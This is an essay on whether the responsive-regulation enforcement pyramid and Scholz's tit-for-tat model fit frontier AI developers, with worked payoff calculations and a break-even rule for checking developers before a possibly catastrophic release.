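# Does the enforcement pyramid fit frontier AI developers? Its assumptions of repeated contact and recoverable harm

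## The enforcement pyramid and what it takes for granted

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers have begun to give these companies duties, such as testing a model before release or reporting a safety incident. A regulator then has to decide how to respond when a company fails to meet one.

Responsive regulation is a well-known approach to enforcement that Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) developed for business in general in *Responsive Regulation*. They advise a regulator to begin with persuasion, turn to harsher measures if the firm cheats, and forgive the firm when it reforms. Scott, in *The regulatory state and beyond*, finds this approach in a 2008 British statute on regulatory sanctions and in the graded penalties of Ireland's Consumer Protection Act of 2007. But Ayres and Braithwaite took many of their examples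 from nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies, and their advice depends on some features of those industries that AI may not share.

### Punish or persuade

Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to settle an old dispute about whether companies obey the law only when they face tough sanctions or whether gentle persuasion works. They found that most regulators favored persuasion, while most scholars of regulation favored punishment. The scholars thought industry had captured the regulators, and the regulators thought the scholars had no idea how to get results. Ayres and Braithwaite considered the dispute unproductive because regulators need to know when to punish and when to persuade.

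Their answer comes from game theory. A player who follows tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other side's previous move. In regulation, a round is one cycle in which the firm complies or evades, and the regulator learns which and can respond. So a regulator playing tit-for-tat doesn't punish the firm while it complies, gets tough once it cheats, and relents when it complies again.

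Two very different arguments support this, and much of the book's appeal is that they reach the same conclusion. John Scholz made the economic argument in 1984. He assumes a firm that cares only about keeping its regulatory costs down, and his argument doesn't require good motives from either side. Both benefit from cooperation. The regulator saves on monitoring and overlooks technical violations, and in return the firm reduces harm in ways the rules don't cover. Each side could do better in the short run by exploiting the other's cooperation, but if both do so, both end up worse off. The firm cooperates because it expects to deal with the regulator again, and cheating now would lose it lenient treatment later. Scholz gives a formula for how much weight the future must carry for cooperation to last.

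Braithwaite based his argument on fieldwork, interviewing executives and watching inspectors at work. He saw firms act in ways that a concern for costs alone did not explain. Nursing homes quite often agreed to expensive changes that inspectors requested, even where the authorities never prosecuted. Managers explained that the law required the changes, or that the inspector was right about what the residents needed. One drug company kept fairly high standards in a poor country that had, in effect, no drug regulation. But Braithwaite also recorded plenty of talk about responsibility without responsible action. He came to think that the same manager has a profit-maximising self and a law-abiding self, which prevail at different moments.

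If that is right, a regulator who only persuades will lose out whenever the profit-maximising self is in charge, and one who mostly punishes will insult people who were trying to do the right thing, some of whom will stop trying. A punitive mining inspectorate also spends more time in court than in mines. Firms hunt for loopholes, the state writes narrower rules to close them, and the rulebook grows without getting any better. In *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, Braithwaite also lists a premise directly relevant to AI, that the regulator has to rely heavily on persuasion where technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

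Tit-for-tat suits the mixed-motive firm because it treats the firm as responsible until the firm shows otherwise, and then gives it a reason to reform. Ayres and Braithwaite support this with an estimate from Chester Bowles, who ran the United States Office of Price Administration for part of the Second World War. Bowles estimated that 20 percent of firms would comply unconditionally with any rule, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the remaining 75 percent would probably comply, but only if the threat of punishing the dishonest 5 percent was credible. This is only an administrator's impression, and it describes a whole economy. There are so few frontier AI developers that 5 percent of them would be less than one firm. At most, the estimate suggests that most developers would watch what happens to any that cheat.

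### From persuasion to revocation

The enforcement pyramid has several levels of response, called rungs, whereas plain tit-for-tat has only two, cooperative and tough. In Ayres and Braithwaite's version, the width of each rung represents the share of enforcement activity that takes place there, which gives the figure its pyramid shape.

The wide base of the pyramid is persuasion. The inspector explains what is wrong and tries to coax the firm into fixing it, and most cases end there. If the firm does nothing, the regulator sends a warning letter. If the letter fails, it imposes a civil penalty, meaning a fine without a criminal charge. The next step is criminal prosecution. After that the regulator suspends the firm's licence or shuts the plant for a time, and at the peak it revokes the licence for good. Fines and prosecutions penalise the firm for breaking the rule but leave it in business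 and able to break the rule again. Suspension and revocation are incapacitating sanctions, which stop the firm from acting.

The particular rungs are only an illustration. Ayres and Braithwaite think this set might suit workplace safety or nursing homes but would not suit banking. They defend the graded shape, mainly because it makes the regulator's threats credible. If a broadcasting regulator's only real power is to take a television station off the air, it can hardly use that power against anything short of an outrage. The station knows this and can ignore the regulator most of the time. Scott calls a pyramid with a large gap above the warning letter a "broken pyramid", and suspects that a regulator who has one may be worse off than a regulator with no formal sanctions at all.

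Gaps in the range of punishments also make serious offences harder to deter. Ayres and Braithwaite imagine five offences of rising seriousness and a law with two punishments. Both punishments are too harsh for the two mildest offences, so the regulator cannot use them there, and too lenient for the worst, so a bold enough firm can find violations that pay whatever the regulator does. A firm that loses nothing by delaying will also hold out and bargain, even over a rule that would cost little to obey. Penalties that rise over time remove the benefit of stalling.

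From this they predict that the more severe a regulator's harshest available sanction is, the more enforcement will take place through conversation, at the base of the pyramid. They call regulators that work this way "benign big guns". The idea grew out of a survey of 96 Australian agencies, in which some of the most powerful hardly ever used their powers. The data could not show whether those agencies regulated any better. Braithwaite presented the theory as tentative and asked for fieldwork to test it.

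Ayres and Braithwaite add another pyramid, aimed at an entire industry. At its base, the industry regulates itself. The next level is enforced self-regulation, in which each firm writes its own rules, and the state approves them and enforces them if the firm does not. The third level is ordinary state rules with discretionary punishment, and the top level is state rules with automatic punishment. If an industry misbehaves, the government can threaten to move all of it up a level.

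### Four assumptions

Ayres and Braithwaite argue that a policy is likely to be robust when theories with opposed views of human motives both recommend it. This is a fair argument about motives, but it doesn't support the assumptions the theories share. Scholz and Braithwaite both assume that the regulator discovers cheating while it is still able to respond, and that it has the means to do so.

The enforcement pyramid assumes repeated contact between regulator and firm. The authors write that "Repeated encounters are required for cooperation to evolve", and they concede that trying persuasion first will fail with a profit-maximising firm that the regulator meets only once. Their example is a customs offender in a foreign country, who has no future dealings to protect and will cheat every time. Even then, they do not recommend automatic punishment for every offence, because the state can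 afford it only for the most serious types. For lesser offences, the state may still do better to ask for voluntary correction, since those who feel bound by the law will comply.

Ayres and Braithwaite also admit that repeated contact has a drawback. When regulators deal repeatedly with the same few firms in one industry, and hire from that industry, they can build cooperation more easily, but they can just as easily become friends with the people they oversee. Ayres and Braithwaite propose bringing in a third party, such as a trade union or an environmental group, that has access to the regulator's information and its own right to sue.

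The enforcement pyramid assumes that the regulator has a severe sanction in reserve. Ayres and Braithwaite stress this more than anything else, and they think the firm's belief in the sanction may matter more than the sanction itself. The British water-pollution inspectors whom Keith Hawkins studied had only trivial fines behind them, but they got compliance by making prosecution look inevitable and humiliating. Ayres and Braithwaite doubt that such a bluff would last long in a country as litigious as the United States.

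They also concede an exception for organisations that are irrational, in the sense that they care neither about behaving responsibly nor about money, so no fine will move them. For these, they say, the regulator needs incapacitating sanctions, as it does for an offence "so lucrative as to be beyond deterrence", where the last resort is to withdraw the company's licence or charter. Braithwaite never met an irrational organisation in his nursing-home fieldwork, but regulators told him of proprietors who had let the state put them out of business rather than take instructions from it.

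They would still try persuasion first on the irrational firm. They argue that such firms are so rare, and so hard to identify beforehand, that the policy will not necessarily cause much regulatory failure. In the next paragraph, though, they call these firms the loose cannons that are likely to do the greatest damage. Rarity is a good reason to tolerate occasional failures of ordinary size, but a much weaker one when the rare failures are also the worst.

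A related problem arises when a firm is not competent enough to comply, which is easy to imagine at a company building something nobody fully understands. Scott reads the pyramid as requiring the regulator to remove such a firm from the market. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest the gentler step of persuading its management to take advice from consultants.

**Timely detection.** Tit-for-tat requires the regulator to know what the other side did. The book argues that inspectors who arrive in a friendly manner get tip-offs, while those who arrive like police officers hear much less. In its example, a mine's safety director takes the inspector aside, explains that head office has refused to pay for a repair, and points to the files that prove it. This supports persuasion as a way to get information, but it assumes that an inspector is on the premises and that an employee understands the danger. The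 book says very little about breaches that stay hidden. Its plainest acknowledgement of the problem is an endnote to the following chapter, citing work by Jonathan Bendor which shows that uncertainty about whether the other player has cheated can undermine tit-for-tat.

The detection lag is the time between a lapse and the regulator learning of it. When the lag is long, a firm profits from cheating for many rounds before anyone responds, so the threat of a response deters it less. If the harm occurs before the regulator learns of the lapse, the regulator cannot prevent it.

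**Survivable lapses.** Ayres and Braithwaite assume, without saying so in their chapter on the pyramid, that society can absorb the damage from a lapse met with leniency. They quote Scholz's point that against a firm that always evades, tit-for-tat "gets stuck with the sucker payoff only once", the sucker payoff being what a player gets when it cooperates and the other side cheats. Scholz means this as a recommendation, which holds provided that the single loss is bearable. Ayres and Braithwaite also want the regulator to give plenty of warning, and enough time to comply, before it escalates. On his website Braithwaite still describes a presumption in favour of trying the lower strategies "until they fail". This whole approach makes sense if one can learn from failure.

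In the chapter, Ayres and Braithwaite come closest to weighing catastrophe when they compare regulatory sanctions with nuclear deterrence. They reassure readers that a severe penalty used by mistake would at most destroy individual firms. They do not ask how much might be destroyed if a regulator made the opposite mistake and was too patient with the wrong firm. The chapter makes no general exception for grave or imminent harm.

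The enforcement pyramid was also meant for dangerous industries such as coal mining, where lapses can kill people. A death is an irrecoverable harm because no later correction, payment or punishment can make it good. The pyramid's assumption about harm must therefore be weaker than that every lapse can be repaired. Roughly, it is that the damage from any single lapse is limited enough for the regulator to accept the risk in exchange for what persuasion achieves over many firms and many years. After a mine disaster, the inspectorate, the other mines and nearly everyone who depends on them are still there, so later dealings between inspectors and mine operators can go differently.

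Later writers state the exception explicitly. In *Smart regulation*, Gunningham and Sinclair (2017) extend the pyramid to enforcement by industry bodies and campaign groups, and name two situations in which a regulator should not climb it step by step. The first is a serious risk of imminent irreversible loss or catastrophic damage, where they think the stakes are too high for a graduated response. The second is when a regulator has only one chance to influence a firm, as with small employers whom inspectors very rarely visit. A tougher first move may then be justified, particularly if the risk is high. The passage is short, and the scope of the first exception depends heavily on how a regulator interprets "serious" and "imminent". A danger that is years away, or that experts dispute, might not qualify.

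### A late report and a dangerous release

Suppose the law gives an AI developer two weeks to report a safety incident, and the developer takes six. The duty to report is an upstream duty, which a company can breach and then put right before any severe harm occurs. In most cases the delay will have hurt nobody. The regulator learns of the breach by the time the report arrives, and it will deal with the same company again over later incidents. It can begin with a telephone call. If the next report is also late, it can issue a warning letter and then a fine, and if reports start to arrive on time, it can let the matter drop. Ayres and Braithwaite designed the pyramid for this kind of case. Enforcement gets harder only if the developer never files, because the regulator may then not know that there was anything to report.

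Suppose a developer releases, without the safeguards the law requires, a model that can help its users kill a very large number of people, for instance by guiding them in making a pathogen. If the model runs only on computers under the developer's control, a regulator that notices within days can order the company to switch it off, and the lapse may be survivable. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that anyone with suitable hardware needs to run it, other people have copies. Revoking the developer's licence would stop it from releasing another model, but neither that nor a warning letter would recover the copies already released.

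## The repeated game between regulator and firm

The economic argument for tit-for-tat comes from a model in Scholz's *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (1984). The model can easily be recalculated with other costs, including those that might apply to an AI developer.

### Four outcomes and what they cost

Scholz started from two pollution disputes in California. In one district, a firm changed its production process instead of installing the scrubber that the law required, and the agency accepted the change. It cut emissions by about 100 tons a year and cost the firm perhaps $2 million a year. In another district, a firm fought a similar rule in court for years. It eventually installed the smallest scrubber the law allowed and ran it as inefficiently as it could. That cut emissions by 75 tons at best and probably cost over $3 million a year, counting lawyers,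 fines and delayed modernisation.

He then imagined two outcomes in which one side exploits the other. If the firm misleads a trusting agency about what its new process achieves, it spends just $1 million, and emissions fall by only 50 tons. If the firm pays for most of the new process and the agency then insists on the scrubber as well, the firm spends $4 million, and emissions fall by 125 tons.

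| | Lenient regulator | Strict regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | Firm −2, agency 100 | Firm −4, agency 125 |
| Firm evades | Firm −1, agency 50 | Firm −3, agency 75 |

Cooperation costs the firm $2 million a year and cuts pollution by 100 tons. The legal battle costs the firm $3 million a year and cuts pollution by only 75 tons, so both sides prefer cooperation. But the firm saves $1 million a year by evading whether the agency is lenient or strict, and the agency gets 25 more tons cut by being strict whether the firm complies or evades. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and if the two meet only once, each does what is best for itself and they end up in the legal battle.

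The firm and the agency that cooperated in California knew the danger. The firm had to develop its process without formal approval, and the agency had to consent tacitly without knowing whether the firm's estimates were right. So the firm reported its progress in formal letters, and the agency would discuss them only unofficially, by telephone.

### How much the future has to count

A firm's concern about stricter treatment later depends on the discount parameter, w, the weight it gives to the next round relative to the current one. Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, gives two reasons why w is less than 1. People value a payoff less the longer they have to wait for it, and the players may never meet again, for instance if one goes bankrupt. Scholz multiplies the discount for waiting by the probability of another round. If a firm values next year's dollar at 80 cents and is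 sure of another round, its w is 0.8.

Call the firm's four payoffs t, r, p and s. The temptation t is what it gets by evading a lenient regulator (−1), the reward r is mutual cooperation (−2), the punishment p is evading a strict regulator (−3), and the sucker payoff s is complying with a strict one (−4). Suppose the regulator plays tit-for-tat. A firm that complies in every round gets r every time, which is worth

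r + wr + w²r + … = r/(1 − w).

A firm that evades in every round gets t once, because the regulator starts out lenient, and p from then on:

t + wp + w²p + … = t + wp/(1 − w).

Complying is better when w is greater than (t − r)/(t − p). But a firm could also evade in one round, comply in the next while the regulator is strict, and evade again as soon as the regulator relents. Its payoffs then alternate between t and s, which is worth (t + ws)/(1 − w²). Complying beats this plan when

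w > (t − r)/(r − s).

Here t − r is what the firm saves by evading once. In the next round it complies under a strict regulator instead of a lenient one, which lowers its payoff by r − s. So the firm does better to comply if that loss, multiplied by w, exceeds the saving. Axelrod proved that if neither constant evasion nor alternation does better than constant compliance against tit-for-tat, no other plan does.

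Scholz added the case of a firm that reconsiders just after it has evaded, when the regulator is about to get tough. For this firm, complying now costs p − s more than evading again, but it brings back a lenient regulator. Putting all the comparisons together, he found that complying from now on is the firm's best plan, whatever it did last time, if

w > the larger of (t − r)/(r − s) and (p − s)/(t − p).

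This is the cooperation threshold, which Scholz calls the minimal cooperative value. He notes that the formula is slightly stricter than necessary for a firm returning from a lapse. With the pollution payoffs, both fractions are 1/2, so the threshold is 0.5.

To test whether a real firm would meet the threshold, Scholz used an estimate that capital costs an average industrial corporation 18 to 20 percent a year, and converted 20 percent into a w of 0.8. He assumed that another round was almost certain as long as the firm and the agency survive. A w of 0.8 is well above the threshold. In present value, complying forever costs the firm $10 million, alternating costs about $11.7 million, and evading forever costs $13 million. These sums hold only if the firm believes that the regulator will notice an evasion, respond to it, and relent afterwards.

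### What raises and lowers the threshold

A second example, about workplace safety, shows how an agency can make compliance more or less attractive. The firm's payoffs are −$9,000 for evading a lenient regulator, −$9,400 for mutual cooperation, −$9,800 for evading a strict regulator and −$10,000 for complying with a strict one. The threshold is 400/600, or 0.67.

Suppose the agency gets better at monitoring basically cooperative firms, so that complying costs $150 more while evading costs the same. The threshold rises to 0.92. Scholz concludes that, in general, the more an agency demands of firms that comply voluntarily, the fewer of them will find it worthwhile. For any given w, complying stops being worthwhile above some standard. By his formula, an extra $200 would bring the threshold to 1, which no firm could reach, since every firm discounts the future at least a little. This is a problem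 for anyone who wants AI developers to meet a very high safety standard and also wants to rely on persuasion.

The agency can make up for a demanding standard by letting firms meet it more cheaply. If a lenient regulator accepts substitutes for what the rules literally require, and this cuts the firm's costs under that regulator by 10 percent, the threshold in the original safety example falls from 0.67 to 0.23.

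Sanctions have a similar effect. Scholz supposes that an evading firm can expect $1,000 in penalties from a strict regulator. A firm that complies gets $150 off, and any firm under a lenient regulator gets $450 off because the regulator finds fewer violations. These penalties lower the threshold from 0.67 to 0.24. The effect depends on how much good behaviour reduces the penalty. If the $1,000 became $5,000 and the discounts stayed the same, every payoff would fall by $4,000 and the threshold would not move. A larger penalty helps only because it allows larger discounts. A fine therefore gives a developer little reason to behave well if the developer expects to pay much the same amount however it behaves.

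### Slow detection

The model so far assumes that both sides learn at the end of each round what the other has done. Scholz relaxes this by defining a round as the time the agency needs to find out, with some fixed degree of confidence, whether the firm complied. Slower detection therefore means longer rounds. If a firm values a payoff one year away at 0.8 of its present value, it values a payoff two years away at 0.8 × 0.8, so doubling the round from one year to two cuts w from 0.8 to 0.64. The threshold stays the same, because all four payoffs double and their ratios don't change. If the agency never finds out, the firm has every incentive to cheat.

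At a w of 0.64, the polluting firm still complies. Extending the calculation to a three-year lag gives a w of 0.51, just above the threshold for compliance, and a four-year lag gives 0.41, which is below it. The lag the regulator can allow therefore depends on how close the firm was to the threshold to begin with.

Checking quarterly would raise w from 0.8 to about 0.95. This would help deter evasion if the benefit of evading shrank along with the round, as it does when a firm saves on running a scrubber. But a company that skips a safety test to launch a product before its rivals may get the whole benefit at once. Under tit-for-tat, the regulator would then respond to a large gain with a single quarter of strict treatment, and shorter rounds would make the penalty even smaller. Frequent checks would still help the regulator find the lapse, but it would have to stay strict for more than one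 round to make the lapse unprofitable.

### An AI developer in the same game

The following illustrative numbers vary the pollution table to show which changes matter most. They aren't estimates of what any developer stands to gain or lose.

A developer may doubt that there will be another round, because the legislature might repeal the law or the company might fail or leave the business. With the original payoffs and an ordinary w of 0.8, a 0.6 chance of another round lowers w to 0.48 (0.8 × 0.6). That is just below the threshold of 0.5, so compliance fails, but only narrowly. Complying forever now costs the developer about $3.85 million, and evading forever costs about $3.77 million. Any chance of another round above 0.625 would restore compliance. Compliance fails here because the developer is less confident that the relationship will last, even though its character and the size of the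 fines are the same as before.

Evading a lenient regulator might bring a developer a profit of $5 million, instead of a cost of $1 million, if skipping a required test lets it beat a competitor to market. If another round is again certain, the threshold becomes (5 + 2)/(−2 + 4), or 3.5. No w can be that high, so no developer complies in every round, however patient it is.

The reason is that the developer does far better by alternating between evasion and compliance than by sticking to either. At a w of 0.8, evading in every round would cost it $7 million and complying in every round would cost $10 million, though at a w of 0.9 complying would be cheaper. If it alternates, it gains $5 million by evading, complies for a round while the regulator is strict, and then gains another $5 million once the regulator has relented. At a w of 0.8 this leaves it $5 million ahead. Axelrod's definition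 of the prisoner's dilemma excludes such cases, because it requires mutual cooperation to be better for each player than taking turns at exploiting and being exploited. Here the average of +5 and −4 is well above the −2 from mutual cooperation. Scholz excludes them too, by assuming that the firm's payoffs are all costs. That's reasonable for pollution control, where the most a firm can hope for is to save money, but less obviously reasonable where breaking a rule can bring in new business.

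Much tougher enforcement could restore compliance. If the gain stays at 5 but a strict regulator imposes a cost of $10 million on a developer that evades and $11 million on one that complies, the threshold falls to 7/9, or 0.78. A developer with a w of 0.8 will then comply, though only just. The $11 million matters more than the $10 million, because an alternating developer is already complying again by the time the regulator gets strict. To deter alternation, the regulator therefore has to impose a high cost for the previous round's evasion on a company that has since returned to compliance.

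This repair depends on quick detection and a high chance of another round. If detection takes two years, w is 0.64 and compliance fails again. With a one-year round and a 0.6 chance of another, w is 0.48, which is far too low. The model also has no payoff for harm so great that it ends the game for everyone.

### When the players know the last round

Scholz points out that if a firm thinks the current round is the last, its w is 0, so it evades. Knowing when the last round will come can also end cooperation long before that round.

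Suppose a law expires after exactly ten annual rounds and everyone knows it. In round ten, the firm saves $1 million by evading and the regulator gets 25 more tons by being strict, regardless of what the other does. Both know this in advance, so nothing they do in round nine can affect round ten. Complying in round nine earns the firm nothing later, so it evades, and the regulator is strict for the same reason. Axelrod describes how this reasoning extends back through each earlier round to the first. Cooperation needs the end to be uncertain, and he thinks that in most realistic settings it is. Axelrod (2000) likewise argues that reciprocity is worthwhile for the players because they do not know when the game will end.

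The argument assumes that the regulator, like the firm, reasons backward from the last round. If the law bound the regulator to play tit-for-tat to the end, the polluting firm would do best to comply for nine rounds and evade only in the tenth, since evading in round nine would save it $1 million and cost it $2 million a year later. A regulator whose commitment is believable can therefore confine the damage to the end of the relationship, but that helps little if the stakes are highest then.

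Scholz argues that if firms expect a change that will make cooperation unrewarding, they will stop cooperating at some point before it happens. He expects the same when firms merely foresee less contact with the agency. An AI developer that expects the legislature to weaken its regulator, or that thinks a single launch will decide who dominates the market, therefore has less reason to comply today, even if it doesn't know exactly when either will happen.

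A firm close to bankruptcy also has a short horizon and cares little about how the regulator will treat it in five years. Scholz also cites his work with Rhee, which found that firms falling behind their peers on general performance standards are the most likely to break the law. In a race between developers, this would make deliberate evasion a bigger worry among the laggards than among the leaders.

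### Rules that never forgive

An alternating firm exploits the regulator's forgiveness, so one might want a regulator that doesn't forgive. Axelrod describes a strategy of permanent retaliation, in which a player cooperates until the other defects and then never cooperates again. Against such a regulator, a firm that evades gets t once and p in every later round, since it has no reason to comply when the regulator will be strict regardless. Alternation no longer works, and the threshold is (t − r)/(t − p).

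| Illustrative case | w | Threshold under tit-for-tat | Threshold if the regulator never forgives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholz's pollution payoffs | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Same payoffs, 0.6 chance of another round | 0.48 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Evasion gains 5 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 0.88 |
| Evasion gains 5, strict payoffs of −10 and −11 | 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.47 |

With the original payoffs, being unforgiving makes no difference. With a gain of 5, it turns a threshold that no developer could meet into one that is demanding but possible. If the strict payoffs are also −10 and −11, even a w of 0.48 is just enough for a developer to comply. So there is an argument for dropping forgiveness when evasion is very profitable, which is when tit-for-tat does worst.

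This approach has serious drawbacks, however. Scholz considers a milder version, the "trigger strategy", in which an agency permanently blacklists a firm once its minor evasions exceed some limit. He agrees that this would discourage occasional cheating, but objects that a firm already on the list has no reason to improve. If the firm is a polluter, the agency settles for a reduction of 75 tons a year when it could have had 100. A blacklisted AI developer would still be building models and would have nothing left to gain by complying. The strategy also depends on the regulator making no mistakes, since one false accusation would put an innocent firm on the list permanently.

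Tit-for-tat can also go wrong after a single lapse, but less badly. If both players use it and one defects once, the other retaliates, the first retaliates back, and the two can keep taking turns defecting forever. For this reason, Axelrod says tit-for-tat is not forgiving enough. He also says it is too forgiving towards players who don't respond to anything, such as one that chooses at random. It still won both of his computer tournaments, though he adds that no strategy is best against every opponent when the future matters enough.

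One rule in between is Robert Goodin's vindictive tit-for-tat, discussed by Ayres and Braithwaite, which answers each defection with several. In an endless game this leads to a spiral of retaliation. Goodin thinks it can work if the game comes in separate episodes, so that the players drop their grudges at the end of each one but remember who retaliates. A nursing-home inspection, with its follow-up visits and then a gap of a year or two, is roughly such an episode. Ayres and Braithwaite accept the point about episodes but reject vindictiveness for a state regulator. They think repeatedly punishing a firm that now complies would undermine the state's legitimacy and, with it, voluntary compliance.

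They prefer a punishment that starts with a short, painful period and ends with the firm back in good standing, sooner if the firm helps to carry it out. The United States Securities and Exchange Commission did something like this when it persuaded the brokerage E. F. Hutton and the oil company Gulf to pay for independent lawyers who reported publicly on their misconduct. This way of punishing is cheap and gives the firm a reason to cooperate. For a developer that profits from evasion, the initial period would have to be painful enough to cancel the profit.

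### Where the model's author expected trouble

Scholz did not claim that cooperation would emerge everywhere. Firms differ in their costs and their concern for the future, so each has its own threshold and its own w. A standard low enough for the least cooperative firm gives up what the others would have been willing to do, while one suited to the average firm pushes some firms into evasion. Ideally, he would have the agency sort firms into similar groups and treat each group differently, but he expects complaints of discrimination. With only a few frontier developers, a regulator could in principle study each one closely, but the others could also easily see any difference in treatment.

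An agency may also be unsure whether a firm is complying. Minor violations are common, and serious ones are hard to find, so inspectors go by other signs, such as the managers' attitude and the condition of the equipment. Scholz expects an uncertain agency to set a lower standard and monitor more than a fully informed one would. How well inspectors know a firm depends partly on their workload. Scholz cites 1,515 sites per inspector at the federal workplace safety agency and 63 at California's milk and dairy division, which had a reputation for being more cooperative.

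The regulator is also tempted to defect. If it wants to cut as much pollution as it can with a fixed budget, applying the same formula to its payoffs in tons gives it a threshold of 0.5 as well. A regulator that expects to lose its powers next year would have little reason to stay lenient. If political support for leniency is worth more to it than 25 tons of pollution, it will be lenient whatever the firm does, and the firm will evade in every round. Scholz describes this as the enforcement equivalent of capture.

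An agency can also exploit firms that comply. In one of his examples, an agency plans to spend $80 on enforcement against each cooperative firm and $100 against each evader. As more firms cooperate, it spends the money left over on watching every firm more closely. Eventually every firm complies and faces the $100 enforcement meant for evaders. No firm can escape this by evading alone, because the agency would turn its spare resources on that firm.

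The firms could resist together, and Scholz thinks a well-organised industry with its own dedicated regulator might bargain the standard down. He expects most industries to fail at this because each firm is tempted to let the others do the resisting. A few AI developers could coordinate more easily than a hundred polluters, although they also compete fiercely. Ayres and Braithwaite criticise modelling enforcement one firm at a time, because firms often follow their industry association's advice on whether to cooperate. The association may recommend compliance to avoid stricter laws for everyone, which gives a developer a reason to comply that isn't included in its own four payoffs.

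## What irrecoverable harm does to the argument

When the agency in Scholz's pollution example trusts the wrong firm, it loses some clean air for a year, but it can be strict the next year. The case for persuasion depends on the loss being limited and on there always being a next year. The pollution figures show how much these two conditions matter.

Suppose the agency, like the firm, discounts the future, valuing a ton of emissions cut next year at 0.8 of a ton cut this year. If it plays tit-for-tat with a firm that is willing to cooperate, it gets a cut of 100 tons every year, which has a present value of 100/(1 − 0.8), or 500 tons. With a firm that always evades, it gets 50 tons in the first year and 75 in every later year, worth 350. An agency that is always strict gets 75 tons a year from either kind of firm, worth 375, because even a willing firm will then evade.

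Starting with persuasion therefore gains the agency 125 tons if the firm is willing and loses it 25 tons if the firm is not. Persuasion first is the better policy unless more than five firms in six are committed evaders, so the agency doesn't need to know beforehand which kind of firm it faces. It can find out by trusting the firm once, and it loses only 25 tons if the firm turns out to be an evader.

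Suppose that each evaded round has a small chance, q, of causing a loss L so great that it ends the game. The firm's calculation hardly changes. Even if q is one in a hundred, the chance of another round after an evasion falls only from 1 to 0.99, which lowers w from 0.8 to about 0.79, still far above the cooperation threshold of 0.5. Roughly the same firms comply. But finding out which firms those are is now dangerous for the regulator, because it risks L every time it trusts an evader.

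### A break-even rule

The alternative is to check firms before they act. Let e be the share of firms that would evade if the regulator trusted them, and let K be the extra cost, per firm and per round, of checking every firm. K covers the inspectors' time, the firm's time, and whatever the public loses while a useful product is delayed. Assume the check stops every evasion.

For each firm it trusts, the regulator then accepts an expected loss of e × q × L, the chance that the firm evades times the chance that the evasion ends in disaster times the size of the disaster. Persuasion first is cheaper only if

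e × q × L < K.

The number of firms makes little difference, since adding firms raises both sides in about the same proportion. Checking first is cheaper when the loss exceeds the break-even value, K/(e × q).

For an ordinary hazard, the rule clearly favours persuasion. If 5 percent of firms would evade, and one evasion in a hundred causes an accident costing $10 million, the expected loss is $5,000 per firm, so a check that costs more than that is not worth making. When the possible loss is very large, a check can be worth making even if it is expensive and disaster is unlikely.

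| Share that would evade (e) | Chance that an evasion ends in disaster (q) | Cost of the check (K) | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.001 | $50 million | $1 trillion |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | $50 million | $100 billion |
| 0.05 | 0.0001 | $50 million | $10 trillion |
| 0.80 | 0.001 | $50 million | $62.5 billion |
| 0.05 | 0.001 | $1 billion | $20 trillion |

These numbers are illustrative. The 5 percent is Bowles's guess, and for frontier AI developers it makes more sense to read e as the chance that a particular developer evades in a particular round. If repeated friendly warnings convinced the 75 percent whom Bowles counts as conditional compliers that the regulator would never punish anyone, e could rise towards 0.80, and the break-even loss would fall towards $62.5 billion.

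The last row supports the other side of the argument, because a check that delays a valuable product by several months could easily cost more than $50 million. At $1 billion, the break-even loss is $20 trillion. A check that stopped only half of all evasions would also be worth less, and every figure in the right-hand column would double.

Nobody knows q for AI, and regulators can't estimate it by counting because they have no long record of evasions that includes catastrophes. They can still use the rule to work out how low they would have to believe q is to justify persuading first. With e at 0.05 and K at $50 million, a regulator facing a possible loss of $1 trillion should persuade first only if it believes that fewer than one evasion in a thousand would lead to that loss.

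A regulator that is unsure about q needs to average over the possible values rather than use the most likely one. Suppose it thinks there is a 90 percent chance that q is one in ten thousand and a 10 percent chance that it is one in a hundred. The average is about one in 900, and nearly all of it comes from the less likely value. The break-even loss is then about $920 billion, compared with $10 trillion if the regulator used only the more likely value.

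The rule has a real weakness. If L is human extinction, and one counts that as an unlimited loss, then any chance above zero justifies any check, however burdensome. The rule is therefore most useful for losses that are enormous but finite. For unlimited losses, people have to decide how small a chance they are prepared to ignore, because the calculation doesn't supply a threshold.

The rule also treats an evasion as a single event, which makes tit-for-tat look better than it is. If the detection lag is two rounds, a trusted evader has two chances to cause a disaster before the regulator responds, so the risk roughly doubles and the $1 trillion in the first row falls to about $500 billion. A firm that alternates between evading and complying poses an even greater risk, because over twenty rounds it evades a trusting regulator ten times. If q is one in a hundred, the chance of at least one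 disaster is nearly 10 percent.

### Why a penalty afterwards is not enough

The threat of a large penalty can't replace inspection as a way to make a developer take enough care if a disaster could cause more harm than the developer has assets to cover. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains why. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 in damage can lose only $30,000, and so treats the accident like one that costs $30,000. Shavell also gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. The utility may build the plant when it should not, and may then spend too little on making it safe.

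In Shavell's model, a firm spends x on care, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x) × L, the cost of care plus the expected harm. At that level, the last dollar of care prevents one dollar of expected harm. A risk-neutral firm that must pay for any harm it causes, but has assets of only y, minimises x + p(x) × y instead. If its assets are a tenth of the harm, it stops spending when another dollar of care would still prevent ten dollars of expected harm. A firm with few enough assets takes no care at all.

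A $50 million safety test that removes a one-in-ten-thousand risk of a $1 trillion disaster would be worth running, because it prevents $100 million of expected harm. But a developer worth $100 billion would expect to lose only $10 million by skipping the test, so the threat of ruin is not enough to make the developer run it.

A very valuable developer has much more to lose. If the developer in this example were worth $1 trillion, its expected loss would be $100 million, and it would run the test without being told to. Any value above $500 billion would be enough. So the counterpoint is sound within limits. A firm's own value can deter it from risking harms up to about that value, and Shavell's utility is a poor guide to how a very large firm would behave.

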